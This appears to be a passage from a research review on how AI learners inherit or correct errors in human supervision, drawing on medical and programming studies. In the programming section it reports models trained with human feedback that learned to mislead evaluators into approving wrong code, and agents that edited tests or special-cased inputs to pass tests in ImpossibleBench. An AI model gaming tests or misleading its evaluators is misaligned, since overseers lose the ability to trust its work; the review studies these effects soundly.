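A grading system can leave out something important even when doctors apply it correctly. Radiologists commonly grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and relies on signs such as bony growths and a narrowed joint. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain on average than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses.

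In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network did better on these measures when it was trained on a diverse group of patients.

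The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade did not record, and a hundred radiologists agreeing on every grade would not add it. Patients' reports are far noisier labels, because two people with the same damage may describe their pain differently, but these differences partly cancel out over thousands of patients. The network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The study doesn't identify the features that the network used or show that treating them would relieve pain.

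Choosing a convenient substitute for the real goal can also produce systematic errors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But health systems spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

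The program did not use race as an input, but it could still reproduce the error in its labels because past bills and treatments also reflect access to care. In the terms of the earlier theory, removing one feature filters out an error only if the remaining features cannot express it.

Changing the target worked much better. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict cost and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted chronic conditions. The cost figures were accurate records of spending, so collecting more of them or checking them more carefully would not have corrected the problem.

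### Comparing doctors' decisions with outcomes

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used later events to look for mistakes in emergency doctors' decisions. They trained a model to predict which patients were having a heart attack, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about whom to test. The doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and these tests rarely found anything. The doctors also failed to test many patients whom the model rated high-risk, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die.

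Doctors see things that the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, so a doctor who disagrees with the model isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers therefore examined what happened to untested patients afterwards. They also compared hospital shifts, since staff on some shifts test more people than others, although similar patients arrive on each. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on a shift with more testing, while low-risk patients gained little.

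The errors had at least two sources. Doctors appeared to use too simple a model of risk, leaving out variables that help predict a heart attack. They also gave too much weight to features typical of one, especially chest pain. The second source resembles an error of representation, because it recurs in patients whose symptoms do not match the stereotype. The first could also reflect a limit on how many facts a busy doctor can combine. Many doctors shared these tendencies, so a model trained to predict their decisions would make better predictions by copying them.

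Outcomes have gaps of their own. A test result exists only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test, which means that the doctor's judgement affects which labels a learner sees. If T means that a doctor ordered the test and x is the information in the record, a model trained on test results learns

P(heart attack | x, T)

which may differ from P(heart attack | x), the risk for everyone with that record. Following untested patients reduces this problem, but a mild heart attack that nobody diagnosed may leave no trace in the data.

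### Models that outperform physicians

AI systems now make better diagnoses than physicians in several demanding tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* of the company's system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

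An earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), compared Google's system AMIE with primary care doctors in text conversations with actors who played patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians also rated it higher on most other aspects of the consultations. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis, because they don't reflect anything the specialists overlook.

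These results show models outperforming doctors, which is the situation weak-to-strong research tries to anticipate, but they don't show that the models learned to do so by correcting doctors' labels. Language models also learn from textbooks, research papers and case reports, many of which record what a biopsy or operation eventually revealed. A model can therefore learn from the confirmed diagnosis as well as from the first doctor's guess. The doctors in the Microsoft comparison were also generalists, and a specialist in the relevant disease would probably do better on some of the cases.

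An accurate model can still share human biases. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on medical questions designed to reveal ten biases. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the question gave survival rates, but 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. They rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases if the patient later died, but never if the patient recovered. Most of these effects were larger than those earlier studies had found in clinicians.

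However, the models took proper account of how rare a disease was when interpreting a positive test result, a classic problem that people often get wrong. Textbooks explain this mistake at length, so the models may have learned the correction along with the error. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only details about the patient, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

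The comparison with physicians suggests that the models did more than copy the judgement of the doctors who reviewed these cases. The models may have learned associations from medical records, research or ordinary writing, or exaggerated a weaker human tendency, as the child learners did when they made an inconsistent language more regular. Neither study traced the biases to a particular set of labels. To do that, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on clinicians' decisions and another on patient outcomes, then compare their mistakes on the same cases.

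## Evidence from programming

Running a program shows what it does, but no automatic check can determine whether it does everything its users need. Psychologists compared novice and expert programmers in the 1980s, and their studies offer evidence about how supervisors think. People and automatic tests now judge large amounts of code written by AI models, and the results offer evidence about what learners do with flawed supervision.

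### How programmers group code

Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, showed 16 lines of code to five novices and five experts, one line at a time and in random order, then asked them to recall as many as they could. Each person did this nine times, with a new order each time. The lines came from three short programs and also fell into five grammatical types, such as assignments and conditions, but neither group knew this. Novices tended to recall lines of the same type together. Experts put the three programs back together, and every expert recalled the lines in the order a computer would run them.

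Another experiment from 1981 used only programming-language keywords, such as IF and ELSE. According to the *Extended Online Appendix* to a review of research on how people understand programs, experts linked the words by their use in programs, beginners relied on everyday language, and intermediates mixed the two. Some beginners remembered BITS, OF and STRING as a phrase.

Weiser and Shertz (1983) repeated the card-sorting experiment of Chi and colleagues with programming problems. Novices tended to group problems by application, such as the kind of business the program was for, while experts grouped them by the algorithm that would solve them. A few programming managers also took part and grouped problems by the sort of programmer they would assign. This suggests that people's categories depend on their jobs as well as their skill.

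These three experiments support a difference in kind, but only in how people group things. The samples were small, and none of the tasks required anyone to judge whether a program was correct. *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, in which students and professionals sorted bugs, comes closer to a reviewer's work. Only professionals formed a coherent group of interface bugs, which arise where parts of a program meet, and only students separated errors involving pointers (variables that store a location in memory) from other errors of data type. But the more senior students sorted much like professionals, so the change appears to come with a few years of practice.

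Beginners may also share fewer mistakes than people who know nothing about the subject. Cooke and Schvaneveldt (1988) asked people at four levels of experience, including some who had never programmed, to rate how closely 16 programming concepts were related. Those who had never programmed agreed quite well, apparently because they relied on the ordinary meanings of the words. Agreement was lower among novices and then rose again with expertise. If labels follow the same pattern, a majority vote should help least when the labellers have never programmed, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The study did not test this, because its participants did not label programs.

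### Questions that novices answer better

Adelson found a class of programming problems on which novices beat experts, which none of the physics studies found in their field. In a second experiment, novices and experts answered questions about eight programs, some about what a program does and others about how it works. For a program that draws a rectangular field with a border, a question about what it does might be whether the field is wider than it is long, and a question about how it works might be which side of the border the program draws first.

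Before seeing each program, people studied a flowchart that showed either what the program did or how it worked. When the flowchart did not match the question, novices were faster than experts on questions about how the program worked, and experts were faster on questions about what it did. Each group also made fewer errors on the questions it was faster on, and this pattern in errors also appeared when people had seen no flowchart. In *When Novices Surpass Experts* (1984), Adelson used a similar design and again found conditions in which novices did better.

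This reversal is stronger evidence of a difference in kind than any of the sorting studies, because the Rasch model rules out reversals. It also occurs where we would expect from the recall experiment, in which the experts organised code by function.

Experts can still think about details. In the 1981 experiment, both groups answered both kinds of question equally quickly when the flowchart matched the question. Experts seem to form a summary by default and a more detailed picture when prompted. The experienced doctors who explained a heart infection without mentioning bacteria may have been doing something similar.

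This kind of default could affect code review. An expert might summarise a password checker as a function that compares two strings and returns yes or no. That summary leaves out how the function compares them, which determines whether its running time leaks information. A prompt to look at timing should then help an expert who knows about such leaks but did not think of them. This is an inference, because Adelson did not ask about faults in the code.

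### When conventions mislead experts

Programmers learn standard ways to do common things, such as setting a counter to zero before a loop. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested what happens when code departs from them. The participants had completed at least two semesters of programming. Each saw one of two programs and had to fill in a blank line. Both programs read numbers until 99999 appears, then print the average of the earlier numbers.

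In the conventional program, the missing line sets the counter to 0. The other program includes the final 99999 in both the total and the count, and compensates by starting the total at −99999 and the counter at −1. With the inputs 4, 8 and 99999, the total comes to 12 and the counter to 2, so the average is 6. If the counter starts at 0 instead, the program divides 12 by 3 and prints 4.

On the conventional program, 37 of 47 people gave the right answer, compared with 3 of 44 on the unconventional one. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the reported statistics fit these counts.) The unconventional program was shorter and had fewer nested parts, so standard measures of complexity predicted that it would be easier. That makes an error of depth a less likely explanation, although working out the trick takes some reasoning. The three people who got the unconventional program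 right took about 4 minutes on average, while those who got it wrong took 2.4.

If most of the wrong answers were the conventional 0, as seems likely, a majority vote of these programmers would have chosen the wrong line with confidence. Anyone who ran the completed program on 4 and 8 would have noticed the mistake immediately.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in blanks in conventional and unconventional programs. The unconventional programs broke what they call rules of discourse, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect its purpose. In one, a variable named LeastLetter ends up holding the letter that comes last in the alphabet. Across both kinds of program, advanced programmers filled in 61% of the blanks correctly and novices 48%, but the advanced programmers' lead was much smaller on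 the unconventional programs.

A shrinking lead is weaker evidence of a difference in kind than a reversal. Under the Rasch model, someone 1.5 units more able than a novice has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question that the novice gets right half the time. On a harder question that the novice has a 5% chance of getting right, the more able person has a 19% chance. The lead drops from 32 percentage points to 14 only because the question is harder. The shrinking lead still fits the idea that experts rely on conventions that novices have not learned, and later work supports this idea more directly. In one experiment summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, Wiedenbeck (1991) found that advanced programmers relied more than novices on telltale fragments of code, and that false fragments tended to mislead people about what a program did.

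Expertise can therefore produce systematic mistakes of its own. An expert reviewer may approve an incorrect program because it resembles a familiar correct one. AI models write very conventional code, so this habit could matter when people review it.

Research has not settled how general these mental structures are. Gilmore and Green (1988) concluded that standard plans depend on the programming language. Davies (1990) found that programmers trained in software design used such plans more than others with similar programming experience. Years of practice alone may therefore not give a supervisor the relevant categories.

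### What models learn from flawed code

Language models train on public code, which contains many mistakes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub. In one experiment, they gave Codex examples of code in the prompt and asked it to write a new function. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples. Only the prompt had changed, so Codex could evidently write better code than it did after the buggy examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped slightly.

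Codex had learned to predict how a file continues, and a file that contains bugs is more likely to contain further bugs, so a model that predicts well will take existing bugs into account. The drop in quality was greater for larger models, whereas in the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger learners copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. However, Codex received the mistakes as clues about the author rather than as labels during training. Greater ability may help a model avoid mistakes when the task is to answer correctly and match them when the task is to continue someone's text.

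Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected single-line bugs that programmers had made in real projects and that were later fixed. They gave Codex the code before each faulty line and compared its next line with the buggy and corrected versions. Codex avoided some of the bugs, but it reproduced the exact bug up to twice as often as the exact correction. The sample included only places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so this ratio does not describe Codex's code in general. The buggy version may also have appeared more often in the training data, because old copies of a file stay online after someone fixes the original.

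Both experiments predate current coding systems, which write whole programs, run them, read the error messages and revise. But *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in seven later models that completed code without running it. On lines where programmers had once made a mistake, the models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. GPT-4 completed 12% of these lines correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary lines. Some of this gap probably exists because the lines people get wrong are harder.

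For systems that can run their code, the more informative mistakes are those that ordinary use does not reveal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 200 feature requests that had led human programmers to write code with security flaws. They gave the same requests to several coding agents. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests but working and secure code for only 10.5%, so more than four-fifths of its working solutions were insecure.

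The *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, a survey of more than 100 models by the security company Veracode, found a comparable split. The models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of the tasks. Newer models were better at writing code that compiled, but hardly better at writing secure code. One would expect this pattern if training had corrected mainly the mistakes that show up when someone compiles or runs a program. But neither study examined how the companies trained their models, and later models may do better. The models could also have made these mistakes without learning them from people, since a feature that makes a security flaw easy for people to introduce may do the same for models.

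### People as judges of programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approve wrong programs. Evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether a model's solution to a programming problem was correct, and the researchers checked their verdicts against thorough tests. The evaluators approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained on human feedback and 47.9% afterwards, although the model had not become better at solving the problems.

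These figures come from one fairly small model and evaluators working under a time limit, so they do not show how often professional reviewers would miss such mistakes. The researchers also did not distinguish programs the evaluators had no time to follow from programs whose faults they would have missed even with an hour.

Comparisons of novices and experts reviewing the same AI-written code seem to be rare. Related evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, while those without one scored 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. People who delegate work while learning a subject may therefore become worse at supervising that work, although a quiz taken soon after a short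 task is weak evidence of effects over a whole career.

There is better evidence that code can pass tests without satisfying experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects (*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but on manual review, none of the passing solutions was ready to use as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

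For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review agents' solutions to real problems from their own projects. The agents were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted, but METR's estimate adjusts for this inconsistency.

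The maintainers objected to some changes for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, and to others for their quality or style. These two types of objection are different kinds of evidence. A change that breaks other code is wrong by anyone's standard, and a better test could have caught it. Whether code will be easy to maintain is a matter of judgement, which may depend on distinctions that no test captures. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the rejection rate applies only to first attempts.

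### What running a program adds

A reviewer's prediction of a program's output depends on how the reviewer understands the code, but the actual output does not. A programmer who is mistakenly sure that a counter should start at 0 still sees the wrong average when the program runs. Biopsies provide a similar check in medicine, but they are slow and expensive, whereas a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes.

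A test consists of an input, the program's behaviour on that input, and a rule for deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable. Only the behaviour is independent of the supervisor, whose choices of input and rule reflect what they think matters. Some rules, such as that a program should not crash, need very little expertise.

More tests catch more mistakes as long as some of the tests can trigger them. If a fault shows up on a fraction q of the inputs that the tester might choose, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

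(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If each test has a 1% chance of triggering the fault (q = 0.01), 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 500 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. If the tester never chooses an input that triggers the fault, q is 0 and no number of tests will find it.

Both gaps occur in widely used tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded the tests in HumanEval, the problem set OpenAI had used to evaluate Codex, about 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, added tests to SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

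A test can also require the wrong behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written description of the task, so an agent could pass only by departing from the description. On one version, which changed a single expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the altered case specially.

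This resembles the choice between giving the right answer and predicting the supervisor. A wrong test is a wrong label, and these agents often found a way to pass it even though they had a written description of the correct behaviour. The experiment measured how already trained models respond to tests they can see, not what models learn from wrong tests during training.

### A test suite that omits simultaneous requests

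Suppose a novice wants a learner to write a function that sells theatre seats. The function checks whether any seats are left, subtracts one from the count and confirms the sale. The novice writes three tests. With two seats left, two customers in a row should each get one. The function should refuse a third customer. The count should never fall below zero.

The learner can write the function in two ways. The locked version makes each request wait until the previous one has finished. The unlocked version does not, so two requests that arrive at nearly the same moment can interfere with each other:

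1. One seat is left. The first request reads the number of seats and gets 1.
2. The second request reads the number before the first has changed it, and also gets 1.
3. Both requests find that a seat is available.
4. Each writes 0 as the new number and confirms a sale.

Two customers now have the same seat. Programmers call this a race condition. The novice's tests send one request at a time, so both versions pass all three tests every time. Even the check that the number never falls below zero would miss the fault, because the number ends at 0.

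The test results show the learner that the function must refuse a customer when no seats are left and update the number after each sale. If the learner tends to omit either step, training on these tests will correct it, even if the novice makes the same mistake when writing code. But the results contain no information about whether simultaneous requests matter, because they would be identical if the theatre had a single ticket desk and didn't need the lock.

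How often the learner writes each version after training depends on how often it wrote each one before. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 60 are unlocked, 20 are locked and 20 contain a fault that the tests detect. If the developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the learner to imitate them, it will write the unlocked version 75% of the time and the locked version 25% of the time. Both versions become more common, but the ratio between them is still three to one.

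Reinforcement learning can widen the gap. In a simple form of it, the learner gives each version i a score that determines its probability p<sub>i</sub>, and each training step changes the score in proportion to

p<sub>i</sub> × (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄)

where r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for that version and r̄ is the average reward. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so r̄ is 0.8 here. The change is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the unlocked version and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the locked one. The version that was already more common gains more, although the tests treat the two alike. If the learner had started out writing the locked version more often, the same process would have favoured that one.

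A learner that already knows about race conditions may keep writing safe code, because the tests don't penalise it. A human rating could do more damage. A novice comparing the programs with and without the lock might see no purpose in it and prefer the shorter program, which would train the learner to leave the lock out. Tests that also reward speed can have the same effect, because waiting for the lock takes time.

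An expert could change the outcome by adding a test that sends two requests at once for the last seat and fails if both succeed. The fault depends on exact timing, so it may appear in only 2% of trials. Ten trials would then catch it 18% of the time, and 100 trials 87% of the time. With 100 trials, the unlocked version would usually fail, and the learner would have a reason to prefer the locked one. The expert has to write this test only once, and it applies to every version the learner writes, whereas a reviewer has to notice the missing lock in each program.

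The supervisor may not need to think of the test. If the learner or another program runs the two requests and displays the result, a novice who has never heard of race conditions can see that something is wrong, because two people hold tickets for the same seat. This works less well for the timing leak in a password checker, because a table of running times looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what an intruder could do with it.

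## Training methods that change which errors are inherited

Plain fine-tuning rewards a learner for reproducing every label, right or wrong. Researchers have tried to change this by altering the training objective, training in stages, discarding doubtful labels and improving the supervision. Most of them measured only overall accuracy, so the type of error each method removes must usually be inferred from how the method works.

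### Rewarding confident disagreement

Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the learner for trusting its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", p the learner's probability, and h the learner's current answer, rounded to 1 or 0. The confidence loss is

(1 − α) × CE(p, w) + α × CE(p, h)

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. This amounts to training the learner towards one mixed target:

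(1 − α)w + αh

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest learners and 0.5 for the others. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". That step is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

Suppose a supervisor is 90% sure that a false proof is sound. Plain fine-tuning trains the learner towards 0.9. If the learner judges the proof unsound and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training reinforces its disagreement with the supervisor. But if the learner also judges the proof sound, the target is 0.975, and the learner becomes surer of the mistake than the supervisor was. When α is 0.5 or higher, no single label can make the target favour the opposite of the learner's current answer. A learner that picks up a mistake in pretraining or early in training will therefore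 tend to keep it.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller learners, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The loss also made learners agree with their supervisors less often, mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, a learner's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

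The method should correct random errors, and errors of depth if the learner can follow the extra steps. It can also correct an error of representation if the learner already makes the distinction that the supervisor misses and applies it confidently. It would reinforce a misconception that the learner had absorbed from human writing. Burns and colleagues did not classify the corrected errors by type.

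Making imitation harder is apparently not enough to improve accuracy. The team tried standard ways of limiting how far training can change a model, such as dropout and stronger weight decay, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the labels made learners worse at simulating the supervisor, especially early on, but no more accurate in the end. The team did not fully tune these methods, so the negative results are tentative.

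### Intermediate models and unlabelled task data

A developer can also divide a large gap between supervisor and learner into smaller ones. Burns and colleagues had a small model label chess puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one. They used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest learners, whose accuracy had levelled off when they learned directly from the smallest supervisors.

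The same procedure brought only small gains in preliminary tests on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because chess was the only setting in which PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student grew.

Suppose each of three steps in a chain corrects 40% of the remaining mistakes of some type. Then 0.6³, or about 22%, of the mistakes survive. If every model in the chain copies the mistakes, they all survive, however many steps there are. A chain seems best suited to errors of depth, since each model may be able to follow a problem slightly further than the last. It would help the code reviewer who has never heard of timing attacks only if some model in the chain had learned about them and relied on that information over the labels.

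Another method trains the learner on text from the task before it sees any labels. In the reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the learner to predict the text of conversations and candidate responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combining this method with stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified using correct answers, brought PGR to about 30–40%.

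The extra training probably made features relevant to the task easier for the learner to use. In the ridge regression model described earlier, those features would have greater strength. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the learner may also have picked up what good responses look like. The method does not target any particular type of error, so if the task data consisted of beginners' physics solutions, the extra training might strengthen the beginners' surface features too.

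A learner can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining included no labels. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two newer networks that had been pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The learners reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Because the supervisor and learners had acquired their features in different ways, this experiment is a somewhat better analogy for human supervision than one that uses two models from the same family.

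### Selecting labels by confidence and consistency

If a supervisor knows when it is likely to be wrong, a developer can discard its doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70–80%. A likely reason is that filtering discards many correct labels along with the wrong ones. Bad confidence estimates do not explain the result, because the supervisor's confidence was usually well calibrated.

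Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, measured the supervisor's consistency instead. They asked it each question several times, reordering the options or paraphrasing the text, and calculated the entropy of its answers, as in the chess study. They trained the learner on the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. A second version kept all the questions but gave more weight to the more frequent answers.

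On all four datasets, labels became less accurate as entropy rose. In one test, Llama2-7B supervised Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. The supervisor scored 80.1%, and the learner scored 78.6% after training on unfiltered labels. The learner reached 84.1% with the same number of filtered examples, compared with 89.1% when trained on correct labels. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 7.1% to 7.4%. For one pair of models, the full filtered set lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50.9% to 45.8%.

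Developers can expose guesses by repeating a question, and can expose some other mistakes by varying the feature that causes them. A supervisor that favours the first option will change its answer when the developer reorders the options. But rewording a ramp problem will not expose the mistake of the physics student who rejects energy solutions on such problems. Replacing the ramp with a spring might, but only someone who knows that the object is irrelevant would think to try it.

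*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement among supervisors with agreement on similar examples. The task was to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. One language model judged each step under three prompts. Three smaller models also continued the reasoning from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least half of the continuations reached the known final answer.

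The first score measures how much these supervisors agree on a step. The second averages that score over the 20 steps most similar in meaning, and some versions also check that the genes are similar. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which then chose the best of eight chains of reasoning. On a type of cell absent from its training data, a reward model trained on 100,000 selected chains had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on all 351,000.

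The main benefit was therefore efficiency. Keeping only the steps that scored highly on both measures gave about 64% with 62% of the labels. Adding steps on which the supervisors disagreed, but whose neighbours had consistent labels, improved the result further. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory that correctly labelled neighbours help a learner override a mistake. But the second score measures only whether supervisors agree in a neighbourhood, so if they all misread a class of steps, those steps will look as reliable as any others.

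### Learning when the supervisor is wrong

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to recognise wrong labels. The network takes the supervisor's internal activations as the supervisor finishes its answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on a source dataset with known answers, applied it to a different dataset without answers, and trained the learner on the labels it rated highest.

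For general knowledge, the researchers trained the network on MMLU and tested the learners on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives average accuracy for the largest learner in each of two model families. The OLMo2 supervisor scored 43.1% and the Qwen3 supervisor 52.6%.

| Training examples | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the supervisor's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
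| Labels with the highest supervisor confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For five of eight learners, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on the same number of correct labels. It was better for one and worse for two. About 98% of the trusted labels were correct, so the learners had few mistakes to inherit. In mathematics, only about 69% of a weaker model's trusted solutions were correct, but a learner trained on them scored 22.0%, compared with 19.6% for training on randomly chosen solutions and 22.9% for training on correct answers.

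A trust function can detect mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently and consistently, which entropy and agreement cannot. To detect a given kind of mistake, it needs examples of it in the source data and a pattern in the supervisor's activations that accompanies it. The function's scores became less reliable when the researchers changed the task format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

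Nobody can read a human rater's activations in this way. A developer might use response times or the rater's record on similar problems instead, but these are much cruder signals. Filtering can also remove all training on a topic. If a trust function correctly rejects all of the physics student's verdicts on ramps, the learner has to rely on what it already knew about them.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

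Li and Cai prove that disagreements among supervisors reveal only how their errors differ. Suppose two supervisors give scores of f + c + e<sub>1</sub> and f + c + e<sub>2</sub>, where f is the truth and c is a mistake that they share. The difference between their scores is

e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>

and c has disappeared. The scores would be exactly the same if the truth were f + c and the supervisors shared no mistake.

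Li and Cai show that with at least three supervisors and a suitable independence assumption, one can determine how useful each supervisor is to the learner, apart from one unknown number that can be found using correct labels. A misconception shared by the supervisors would usually violate this assumption, as it would in Dawid and Skene's method.

Supervisors with different training should share fewer mistakes, so it makes sense to combine people or models that learned a subject in different ways. But adding a second supervisor does not always help. In the table above, keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed helped the OLMo2 learner but did slightly worse than random selection for the Qwen3 learner. Goel and colleagues also found that accurate models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

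The learner's own knowledge provides another possible check. If the learner confidently disagrees with all its supervisors, either side could be wrong, but the disagreement shows an expert which case to examine. This check fails when the learner shares the supervisors' misconception or has already learned to imitate it.

### Training on easy cases

Training only on cases the supervisor finds easy should keep many errors of depth out of the labels, but the chess models trained on easy puzzles did not improve on the hardest ones.

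Burns and colleagues also tested the idea on language tasks. They defined an example's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently got it right, then trained learners on equal-sized sets of correctly labeled examples, each with a different limit on difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, so easy ones were less informative even when their labels were correct. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well.

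In a preliminary version closer to human supervision, they had GPT-4 compare questions and rank them by difficulty. Learners trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did well on the hard ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, and some of these were easy for small models because of the extra context, so the "hard" set may not have been very hard.

A case can also seem easy to a supervisor who misunderstands it. The physics student may mark ramp problems quickly and confidently, so choosing the cases the student finds easy would keep these errors of representation. Even perfect labels on easy cases may leave the intended rule unclear if surface features always match the right principle in those cases.

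*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports failures of this kind. The researchers tested methods that generalise from easy to hard cases, and methods that use no labels, on data where another feature was more prominent than the intended one. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, but the predictions of every method except an ensemble of simple probes matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. On online comments, most methods' answers tracked general toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

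In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh suggests avoiding the jump in difficulty by training a model on a subject that people can check well and that may be as hard as the one they cannot. Ansh's example is the design of secure cryptographic protocols, which may be no easier than AI safety research but has received far more work. Developers could train a model with strong supervision in cryptography and hope that its good habits carry over to safety research. This would reduce errors of depth and representation in the labels, but the model may behave differently in the new subject. Ansh offers the idea as an intuition, without an experiment.

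### Eliciting answers without labels

The coherence method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues searches for labels that a model can easily predict from one another. Because the learner never sees a supervisor's labels, it cannot inherit any type of error from them, but it is uncertain which pattern the search will find.

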